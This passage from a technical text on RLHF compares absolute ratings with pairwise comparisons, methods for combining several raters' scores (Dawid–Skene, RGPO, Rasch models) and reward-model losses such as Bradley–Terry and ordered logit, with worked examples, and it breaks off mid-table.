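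The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good", with "neither good nor bad" in the middle. Another 14 students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether students gave the same answer both times. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

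| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between all raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| After also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After removing disputed translations instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

With all the students included, neither format was more reliable than the other. Standardising the five-point ratings raised agreement on them to 0.28. This method subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes differences in how harshly raters score and how much they avoid the ends of the scale. Comparisons have no equivalent correction.

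The result of 0.51 against 0.39 is the most favourable to absolute ratings, and it depends heavily on the filter. The researchers removed students whose repeated answers fell below a chosen level of consistency, with a different cut-off for each format. This left eight people in one group, half the original number, and five in the other, about a third. When the researchers removed disputed translations instead, comparisons scored slightly higher. Students' repeated answers were also more consistent when comparing, though with such small groups the difference could easily be chance. They found comparing slightly easier.

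Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later cited only the filtered figures as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge in translation. The full results support only the weaker claim that comparisons were not clearly more reliable. The paper's better argument is that a preference, unlike a rating, doesn't show how good either translation is. The students who compared translations also found it hard to choose between two that were similar or similarly bad.

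The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label and compared the models' scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human translator's version. A good reward model should give high scores to translations that need few edits, so a more negative correlation is better. Both correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the model trained on five-point ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train the translation system with reinforcement learning. The system's BLEU score, which measures how closely its wording matches human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the five-point reward model and to 27.8 with the comparison model.

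The advantage of the students' five-point ratings over their comparisons probably came mostly from what each format records and how the models learned from it, rather than from the ratings being better evidence of quality. The researchers also ran a version without raters, in which a program produced the labels by matching each translation against a human one, and the gap was as large as with the students. The correlations in that version were −0.26 for scores and −0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU results were 28.2 and 27.8. The same 800 translations produce 800 scores but only 400 comparisons, and scores show how good each translation is as well as which of two is better.

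The human ratings also played a limited part in training. To avoid overfitting, the researchers drew about four fifths of the training batches from 90,000 translations that a program had scored. The experiment shows that a small set of five-point ratings can improve a system, and that we can't assume comparisons are better. It doesn't show whether crowdworkers rating long chatbot replies would produce the same pattern as students rating single sentences.

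### Scales without fixed steps

Raters can also choose their own numbers. In magnitude estimation, the rater sees a reference reply with a set value, such as 100, and scores other replies in proportion, so a reply half as good gets 50. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested this on chatbot replies to Reddit conversations in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*. They gave four groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers the same 50 conversations, each with three machine-written replies to judge for readability and coherence. The intraclass correlations below count differences in how severely workers rate as disagreement.

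| Method | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference always worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude estimation, a program sets the reference value | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |

These figures probably describe the average of all 40 raters, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for the translation students. When Santhanam and Shaikh split a group in two, both halves usually had lower figures than the whole, as expected if the figures describe averages, since an average of fewer raters is less reliable. If so, one worker's readability score on the six-point scale had a reliability below 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for magnitude estimation with a fixed reference.

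The researchers conclude that continuous scales are more reliable than fixed steps, but their experiment changed two things at once. The magnitude groups could use any number from 0 to 999, and they had a human-written reply to compare against. The six-point group's scale included no such reply. The reference reply may have mattered more than the range of numbers, since reliability for readability fell from 0.95 to 0.83 when only the reference's value changed. A six-point scale with a sample reply for each step might have done as well.

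The reference may also have raised agreement without making the ratings more useful. Readability and coherence scores correlated at 0.79 when the reference was always worth 100, but at only 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Workers who give both qualities nearly the same number will agree with one another, but developers will learn less about either quality. Magnitude estimation also took longer than the six-point scale, 43 minutes compared with 33.

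A slider offers a continuous scale without a reference value. Santhanam and Shaikh left such scales for future work, so their results are not evidence for sliders. But they cite experiments by Belz and Kow that favoured continuous scales for judging machine-written text, partly because some people avoid the ends of a scale with fixed steps.

### Evidence from newer systems

The chatbots in these dialogue experiments wrote short, often incoherent replies, and a scale that separates sense from nonsense may not separate two competent answers. Recent work with stronger chatbots uses both ratings and comparisons, but mostly to study the chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which examines how alike different models' answers are, collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 750 replies to open-ended prompts. It also collected strong and weak preferences between replies, for 31,250 labels in all.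 Because 25 people rated each reply, others could use these data to check whether the two formats rank replies in the same order. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, had 15 people compare replies on a five-point scale without seeing its scoring guidelines, so their answers reflect personal reactions more than a designer's standard.

Fewer studies have tested the formats directly. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 ratings and on preferences for the same replies, and the best results from ratings and preferences were similar. Ali and colleagues also tested scale formats, but their results depend on how the chatbot learns from the labels.

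The clearest recent result in favour of comparisons comes from the aesthetic judgements in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items from 1 to 5. Standardising the scores would not have closed this gap, because rank correlations already ignore how harshly each expert rates. But the comparisons probably gave several answers about each item, while a rating was a single answer, and that alone could make comparisons look steadier.

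The experts also used the five points very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%. A 5 from the first expert may therefore indicate much stronger approval than a 5 from the second.

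## Combining the scores of several raters

The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* differed in how they used a five-point scale. Raters who differ this much can agree about an item and still give it different scores. A project that wants one label per reply has to combine the scores, and the method it chooses affects which disagreements reach the reward model.

### The parts of a score

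Statisticians often write a score as a sum:

score = reply quality + rater severity + particular reaction + noise

Reply quality here means the average score the reply would get from everyone in the pool of raters. Severity is a consistent shift in a rater's scores, negative for a harsh rater. The particular reaction is the rater's personal opinion of this reply. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored the reply again tomorrow.

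Suppose the jumper reply would average 3.6 across the whole pool. The rater who gave it a 3 might be half a point harsher than most people, dislike the advice to scrub (−0.3) and be in a good mood that day (+0.2):

3.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0

The developers see only the rater's score of 3. If the rater scores many replies, they can estimate how severe the rater is. To separate the rater's particular reaction to a reply from noise, they would need repeated ratings of that reply, so analysts usually treat the two as a single term. The pool's average of 3.6 already includes any mistake that most of the pool shares.

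### Averages, medians and votes

Here are three invented sets of scores, with the labels that four simple rules would produce.

| Five raters' scores | Mean | Median | Most common score | Mean of the three closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 5, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 5 and 2 tie | 2.33 |

Averaging the scores reduces the effects of raters' severity, their individual reactions and random noise. If three raters err independently and each is typically off by 1 point, their average is typically off by about 0.58. Some severity remains, so a reply that happens to be scored by two harsh raters gets a low label. This matters less when the same people score both replies to a prompt, as HelpSteer2's raters did, because their severity cancels out when the replies' scores are compared. It still distorts comparisons between replies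 to different prompts.

The median limits the influence of an extreme score. In the first row, the median is the same whether the last rater gave a 1 or a 3. That helps if the 1 was a careless click, but hurts if it came from the only rater who knew about wool. The median also wastes information when all the raters are careful. If their errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is about as precise as the mean of 2.2 scores, which is like throwing away roughly a quarter of the ratings.

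Choosing the most common score ignores the order of the scale, and with few raters the scores may tie. Voting suits comparisons better because they have only two or three possible answers, but it improves accuracy less than one might expect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that individual raters matched the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three matched them 77% of the time. If the raters had made independent mistakes, the majority would have matched the researchers 81% of the time, so either the raters tended to go wrong on the same pairs or the researchers' own labels were inconsistent.

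### How many raters to hire

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from differences in reply quality, as defined above. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured r, the reliability of a single rating, for crowdworkers who read 200 conversations about films. About five workers rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities. r was 0.30 for both accuracy and satisfaction, and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Applying the formula to these values gives the following figures.

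| Raters per conversation | Accuracy or satisfaction | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The first few raters improve reliability most. Going from one rater to three adds 0.26 to the reliability of a satisfaction score, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.09. Twenty people judging humanness are only a little more reliable than five judging satisfaction, so asking a clearer question may be more worthwhile than adding raters.

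The formula also helps explain a puzzling result from Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment. Keeping only the eight most consistent of their 16 students raised agreement between individuals from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation system trained on the filtered ratings had the same BLEU score as before. If every student rated every translation, the average of all 16 had a reliability of about 0.86 and the average of the best eight had about 0.89, so the filter made the labels only slightly more reliable.

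A project with a fixed budget has to choose between more raters per reply and more replies. Suppose it can afford 30,000 ratings with a single-rater reliability of 0.3, and wants to estimate a chatbot's average quality. The squared error of the estimate has two sources:

squared error = quality variance / replies + rater variance / total ratings

The second term is the same however the team spreads the ratings, and the first shrinks only with more replies. One rater for each of 30,000 replies therefore gives the smallest squared error. The squared error is 1.6 times as large with three raters for each of 10,000 replies, and 2.2 times as large with five raters for each of 6,000. Similar reasoning applies to a reward model, because it learns patterns that hold across many replies, and errors in individual labels partly cancel out during training.

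NVIDIA's results, by contrast, suggest that using several raters per reply can improve a reward model. The original HelpSteer had one rater for each of roughly 40,000 replies, while HelpSteer2 had at least three for each of about 21,000. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on each set, and the resulting reward models scored 66.1% on RewardBench with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. They report that agreement between raters was crucial in early trials. However, HelpSteer2 also had more varied replies, prompts from real users and raters who scored two replies in sequence, so the extra raters may explain only part of the gap.

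The calculation also leaves out that several scores for one reply let a team identify careless raters and set aside disputed replies. Test sets need several raters because a wrong label there directly lowers the score of a model that answered correctly. A sensible compromise is to collect one score for most replies and several for a random sample, then use the sample to estimate reliability and severity.

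### Correcting for severity

Raters A and B, who scored the same five replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, show what a correction can do. A's average was 3.0 and B's was 3.8. Subtracting each rater's own average gives these scores:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater B | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The average squared gap between the raters falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and interval alpha, the measure of agreement used earlier, rises from about 0.80 to about 0.96. Full standardisation, which also divides by the spread of each rater's scores, raises it to only 0.97. The correction increases disagreement on one reply. A and B both gave the last reply a 5, but their corrected scores differ by 0.8 because B could not give a score above 5.

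Now suppose A and B scored different replies, and B's came from a better chatbot. The scores could be the same as before, but B's average would be higher because the replies were better. Subtracting each rater's average would erase the difference between the chatbots, and a 4 from B would count for less than a 4 from A for an equally good reply. The scores alone don't show whether a rater was generous or had better replies to rate.

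Assigning replies at random helps, but only if each rater scores enough of them. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, so the average of ten random scores is typically off by 0.40 through chance, which may be as large as the severity a team is trying to remove. With 100 scores, the typical error is 0.13. Dividing by the rater's spread is riskier still. If a rater gives nine 4s and one 5, full standardisation puts the 5 three standard deviations above the rater's average, whereas rater A's 5 is 1.4 above.

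A more careful approach estimates quality and severity together. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) did this for people who chatted with one of several bots and rated the conversation from 1 to 4. The researchers modeled each score as depending on two unknowns, the bot's quality and the rater's bias (how severe or lenient they were), and assumed that the bias was probably near zero. This assumption keeps corrections small for raters with few scores. In the simplest case, where the quality of each reply is known and bias varies as much as everything else in a score, the correction is half the observed gap for a rater with one score and 90% of it for a rater with nine.

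The many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the mathematician Georg Rasch, also avoids treating the steps of the scale as equal. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

log(odds of k over k − 1) = reply quality − rater severity − threshold for k

A harsher rater has a higher severity in this formula. The thresholds, which the model estimates from the data, measure how hard each step of the scale is to reach. Suppose a reply has quality 1 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. When choosing between a 3 and a 4, a rater with severity 0 gives the higher score 62% of the time, while one with severity 1 does so 38% of the time. Raters don't all have to score the same replies, as long as a chain of shared replies connects them. HelpSteer2's raters seldom had many replies in common, but each reply had several raters, which probably linked most of the raters.

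*Rating the Raters* (2026) used a model of this kind to compare people with language models as judges of hateful comments. It fitted the scale to human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity on that scale. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. However, a single number per rater cannot show that someone is strict about errors but relaxed about style. The model gives that person an average severity and treats the difference as noise.

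It is unclear how much of the disagreement in chatbot ratings comes from differences in rater severity. Müller and colleagues argue that severity hid nearly all the signal in their data, because a model without a term for it gave a reliability of zero for 17 of their 18 qualities. But those zeros look more like a failure in fitting the simpler model than evidence about severity. The formula behind their figure of 0.30 also counts severity as error, so with randomly assigned conversations the two results should have been about the same. Ordinal alpha for satisfaction, which also counts severity as disagreement, was 0.28. For Kreutzer's students, standardising the ratings raised agreement by only 0.05.

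### Keeping the closest scores

HelpSteer2 kept the three closest of up to five scores for each reply, rather than modeling its raters. It then discarded a prompt and both its replies if the remaining helpfulness scores for either reply differed by more than 2 points. This step removed about 10% of the samples.

When raters are split, this rule can give very different labels to replies with similar scores. The second and third rows of the table of invented scores both have a mean of 3.4, but after the rule drops the two most distant raters, one reply gets a label of 4.67 and the other 2.33.

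The limit of 2 points is also a weak filter. Any five scores on a five-point scale include three within 2 points of one another, because at least three must fall in the range 1 to 3 or the range 3 to 5. If a team picks the closest three scores for each reply separately, even five random scores will pass. HelpSteer2's filter still removed some data, perhaps because the team kept the same three raters for both replies or because earlier checks had left fewer than five scores.

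In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters compared replies on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. Because ties weren't allowed, at least three of any five raters must prefer the same reply, and their answers can't be more than 2 points apart. Five answers therefore always meet the limit, so the 10% of pairs that failed must have had fewer than five usable answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, which they excluded. Any fifth answer would have kept this pair in the data as a clear win for whichever reply the fifth rater preferred.

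These filters nevertheless seem to have improved the reward model. Wang and colleagues' best version under ordinary training scored 93.7% on RewardBench. When they put back the pairs with wide disagreement, the score fell to 92.7%, and when they also used every answer instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3%. The differences are small, and the team had used RewardBench to choose among versions of each model. Every RewardBench pair also has an accepted winner, so the benchmark can't show whether the filter threw away legitimate minority opinions.

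### Estimating whom to trust

Filters are applied to one reply at a time, so two raters who are usually wrong outvote one who is usually right. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that uses each rater's whole record. It can be applied to comparisons with three possible labels (A better, tie, B better).

1. Make a first guess at the true label of each pair, for example by majority vote.
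2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the true label is A better, tie or B better. This produces a table of nine probabilities, called a confusion matrix.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with no ties. The first prefers A and the others prefer B. The first rater's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Each of the other votes multiplies the odds for B by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so together they multiply them by 2.25. The odds are therefore 9 to 2.25 in favour of A, a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B.

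The confusion matrix records which mistakes a rater makes, so the method can correct a steady habit, such as calling too many ties. It has no term for a rater's particular reaction to one reply, so it treats that reaction as a mistake. It also estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with the others. If every question is about laundry and the other raters all recommend hot water, a textile chemist who knows better will look unreliable.

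The plain method also ignores the order of the labels. On a five-point scale, it needs a table of 25 probabilities for each rater, 20 of which are free to vary, and few raters score enough replies to estimate that many. Ordinal versions have fewer values to estimate because they assume that each reply has a position on a hidden scale and that a rater gives a 4, for example, when the quality they perceive falls between two cut-off points.

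### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues apply the Dawid–Skene method to chatbot training in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They reduce each rater's answer to "A better", "tie" or "B better", estimate the true label of each pair, and drop the pairs whose most likely label is a tie. They then weight the remaining pairs by how strongly the reliable raters agreed.

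The weight is based on a consistency score, which is 1 minus the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the raters' votes. For five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote scores 1, a vote of 4 to 1 scores 0.28 and a vote of 3 to 2 scores 0.03. Another formula converts these scores into weights between one half and 1, so a pair that splits the raters evenly still gets a weight of one half.

The researchers tested RGPO with several training methods, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, whose labels came from 227 raters. They show how often a language model judge preferred the trained chatbot's replies to those of an older GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for reply length.

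| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, and the weights helped only when combined with them. Results varied with other chatbots and training methods. With Qwen2.5-7B and DPO, the Arena-Hard figure fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, while with Qwen and a method called SimPO, the AlpacaEval figure rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

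RGPO also discards many more pairs. Under RGPO, 29% of MultiPref's pairs were ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing disputed pairs, which a simple vote count could also do. Isolating the value of modelling each rater would require comparing RGPO with a filter that drops the same number of pairs by vote count alone.

HelpSteer2 gives some reason to suspect that filtering matters more. The public data don't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues used each score's position in the list instead. They treated all the first scores as coming from one rater, all the second scores as coming from another, and so on, which gave them six "raters" in place of about 1,000 people. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which they take as evidence that the positions capture real differences in how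 people rate.

A simpler explanation is that HelpSteer2 brought in a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed. If the scores are in the order of collection, the later positions contain mostly difficult replies, and even excellent raters would look unreliable there. The Dawid–Skene method has no term for the difficulty of a pair, so it can't account for this. RGPO still raised Llama-3's AlpacaEval score on HelpSteer2 from 28.8% to 31.8%, though it probably didn't learn which raters to trust. Llama-3 had scored 30.3% before any of this training, so half of the gain only made up for an earlier loss.

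### Learning to predict what other people would say

Dawid–Skene methods estimate one true label. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict how a larger population would spread its answers over the scale, which makes sense where people legitimately differ. They collected answers from 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to 1,020 questions on social attitudes, such as how comfortable people felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings. The answers were on a scale from −5 to 5. They used up to 18 people's answers to predict the answers of 19 others.

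The baseline was regularised averaging, which takes the share of people who gave each answer and moves it towards the typical distribution of answers across all questions. This prevents extreme predictions from small samples. The alternative was a small neural network that received each person's answers separately and could learn how they related to everyone else's.

| Answer scale | People the network needed to match 18 people under averaging |
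|---|---|
| Two points | About 17 |
| Five points | About 10 |

On the five-point scale, the network needed about 44% fewer people than averaging, and with all eleven points it needed 54% fewer. Averaging predicts the share of people who will answer 3 or below by counting how many in the sample did so, and it treats a 3 the same as a 1. The network can use the difference between those answers, which a two-point scale doesn't record. If a person who is usually harsh gives a 3, others will probably score higher, but if the same person gives a 1, others may be negative too.

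The researchers suggest that such networks could make RLHF cheaper. When they changed the goal to one closer to reward model training, the saving on the five-point scale fell to 29%. In their example, a project collects 20 scores for each of 10,000 items, or 200,000 scores. With the network, it would need 14 scores per item, plus 20 extra scores on each of 1,000 items to train the network, for a total of 160,000.

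Few chatbot projects collect 20 scores per reply. At three scores for each of 10,000 replies, averaging needs 30,000 scores. Even if the network needed 29% fewer, it would use about 21,000 scores plus the same 20,000 for training, which is more than averaging needs. In the experiment, the same people also answered every question, which let the network learn each person's habits. Kagrecha and colleagues acknowledge that when different people rate different items, the network may need more training data and information about the items and the raters.

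## Training a reward model on graded labels

After each reply or pair of replies has a label, developers choose a loss function, which determines what the reward model learns from those labels. Raters who choose "much better" rather than "better" don't specify how far apart the two ratings are, so any loss function that uses their answers has to assume or learn that distance.

### Three losses for absolute ratings

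The simplest choice for absolute ratings is squared error. To build the HelpSteer2 reward models, Wang and colleagues added a layer to a language model that turns its internal state at the end of a reply into five numbers, one for each quality. Each number has its own penalty:

loss = (predicted score − label)²

For the jumper reply, which has a label of 3.67, a prediction of 2.9 gives a loss of 0.59 and a prediction of 3.5 gives a loss of 0.03. All steps on the scale count equally, so predicting 1 when the label is 2 gives the same loss as predicting 4 when the label is 5. The total loss is lowest when the model predicts the average label, so if half the raters give a certain kind of reply a 1 and the other half give it a 5, the model learns to predict 3, even though no rater chose 3.

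Classification treats the five ratings as separate categories. The model assigns each one a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's score. Developers can then calculate an expected score, as the MILABOT team did with fixed weights from 1 to 5. Training requires no assumption about the distances between ratings, and the model can represent a split between 1s and 5s.

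Cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the ratings, as it did for MILABOT's network. If a rater gives a 4, a model that assigned 40% probability to a 4 and 60% to a 5 has the same loss, 0.92, as one that assigned the 60% to a 1, although their expected scores are 4.6 and 2.2. Both models would still learn the right probabilities with enough labels, but when labels are few, the loss makes no use of the fact that 5 is closer to 4 than 1 is.

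Wu, White and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. They combine classification with squared error and let the model learn how much weight to give each. On six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with rating scales of two to six levels, the combination usually beat either loss alone. However, a program generated the ratings from the true scores, so the test did not include the harshness or carelessness of real raters.

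Their objection applies better to MILABOT's network than to the method they set out to improve, which comes from *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023). That method's model predicts a single number and compares it with boundaries between the ratings, so the penalty already grows as the prediction moves away from the right rating. White and colleagues placed the boundaries so that the model gave each rating as often as the rater did, which means the boundary for a 5 is high if the rater seldom gives one.

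The ordered logit model also uses a single number and boundaries, but learns the boundaries, called thresholds, together with the rewards. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give its standard form:

probability of a rating of k or lower = σ(threshold for k − reward)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The model needs four thresholds to separate five ratings. It assumes that the ratings have an order, but it learns the size of each step. It also assumes that all raters place the thresholds in the same positions, so a harsh rater's scores will make replies look worse than they are unless the developers add a severity term like the one in the many-facet Rasch model.

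### Turning several scores into one reward

HelpSteer2's five predictions still have to become one reward. Suppose the Eiffel Tower reply with the wrong date scores 3 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence. With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose, its reward is:

0.65 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.35

The maximum reward is 7.6. If the jumper reply scores only 1 for helpfulness but the same for the other two qualities, its reward is 4.05. Because the weights in the sum are fixed, one point of correctness always adds as much to the reward as about 1.23 points of helpfulness, whether the user wants a poem or the dose of a medicine. A coherent reply that is useless and completely wrong still gets a reward of 1.8.

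Meta chose between the scores of its two reward models instead of adding them. According to *Llama 2*, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A high helpfulness score therefore could not make up for a very low safety score. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe replies, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe.

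### The Bradley–Terry loss

Graded comparisons need a different loss because the label belongs to a pair of replies. The starting point is Thurstone's model, in which a rater perceives the difference between two replies with some error. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Write d for the reward of reply A minus the reward of reply B. The rater prefers A whenever the error is greater than −d. For a logistic error, the probability of that is σ(d):

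probability that the rater prefers A = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the raters' errors are independent, the probability of all their choices is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, to which each pair contributes:

loss = −ln σ(d)

In this loss, d is the reward of the preferred reply minus the reward of the other. When d is 1, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.31 when the model scores the other reply 1 point higher. The size of the gradient with respect to d equals the probability the model gives to the other reply, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

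*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pairwise comparisons as the most common way to train a reward model, and notes that it needs no absolute labels. The resulting rewards have no fixed range. On RewardBench, rewards from the best Bradley–Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues recommend models trained with squared error for tasks such as removing poor replies from training data, because their scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and each score has a meaning.

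### Adding the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response a rater preferred, not how strongly. Lambert says no method of using preference strength has become standard. Three of the methods adjust the plain loss by hand.

Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards:

loss = −ln σ(d − margin)

Afsharrad and colleagues give margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest option. When the rewards of a "significantly better" pair differ by 1, the loss is −ln σ(1 − 3), or 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin. The difference has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.31. Meta reasoned that ranking clearly different replies correctly matters most for improving the chatbot. Lambert shows that margins can also come from absolute ratings. For example, replies rated 5 and 2 have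 a margin of 3.

HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies the loss instead:

loss = −strength × ln σ(d)

"Much better" has a strength of 3, so a pair with that label and a reward difference of 1 has a loss of 3 × 0.313, or 0.94. This has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data. Strong preferences count for more when they conflict with weak ones, but the loss doesn't require the reward difference to be any particular size.

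Soft labels treat the strength as a probability that the preferred reply really is better, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. With p for this probability, the loss is:

loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. For a p of 0.95, this happens at a reward gap of 2.94, and training narrows the gap if it grows beyond that. The other losses keep falling as the gap widens, though more and more slowly.

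| Loss for the strongest preference | Loss when rewards differ by 1 | Pressure to widen the gap | Gap where the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | None |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | None |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.94 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these adjustments comes from a model of how people choose between "better" and "much better". Developers have to pick the margins, multipliers or probabilities themselves, and pick them again whenever the scale changes.

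### Learning the thresholds

Their alternative applies the ordered logit model to the difference in rewards. The rater still perceives the difference with a logistic error, but the answer now depends on where the perceived difference falls among several thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and reply A's reward is 1 point higher than reply B's.

| Rater's answer | Perceived difference | Calculation | Probability |
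|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 2 | 1 − σ(2 − 1) | 0.27 |
| A better | 0.5 to 2 | σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) | 0.35 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(0.5 − 1) − σ(−0.5 − 1) | 0.20 |
| B better | −2 to −0.5 | σ(−0.5 − 1) − σ(−2 − 1) | 0.14 |
| B much better | Below −2 | σ(−2 − 1) | 0.05 |

*The probabilities add up to 1 before rounding.*

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual answer. For "A much better" it is 1.31, the same as the margin loss with a margin of 2. The two methods differ for the answers in the middle. If the rater said "A better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.25, halfway between the thresholds, so training reduces any wider gap. If the rater said "about the same", training moves the rewards closer together, so ties, which many projects forbid or throw away, become useful evidence. With only two possible answers and one threshold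 at zero, the model is identical to Bradley–Terry.

The thresholds need a penalty to keep them from growing without limit. Suppose the rater in the example answered "A better". The model gave that answer a probability of 0.35, for a loss of 1.04. Multiplying every reward and threshold by 10 raises the reward difference to 10 and the thresholds on either side of it to 5 and 20. The probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.007, although the model still ranks all replies in the same order. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts the reward difference for every training pair between the right thresholds, scaling up the rewards and thresholds always lowers the loss, so there is no best solution.

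Real labels contain contradictions, which counteract this growth. But a large model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise many of them, and the researchers trained theirs for eight passes through the data. They found that the thresholds kept growing without a penalty, so they added a small multiple of the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. In the example that sum is 8.5, and multiplying everything by 10 would raise it to 850.

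They also tried symmetric thresholds, in which "A much better" begins as far above zero as "B much better" begins below it. This makes sense if raters treat both positions alike. Separate thresholds could account for a habit such as favouring the second reply, which HelpSteer2-Preference's raters chose slightly more often than the first, but they also make it easier for the model to fit noise.

Another version, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for each threshold instead of calculating the probability of an answer, so it penalizes large mistakes more heavily. If the rater in the example had said "B much better", the all-threshold loss would be 6.04, compared with 3.05 for the ordered logit.

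### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same raters gave both absolute ratings and graded comparisons for the same replies, so the two kinds of label can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks. They trained some of the comparison models first on the helpfulness ratings, using squared error, and then on the comparisons.

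| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, five qualities | 92.4% | Not tested |
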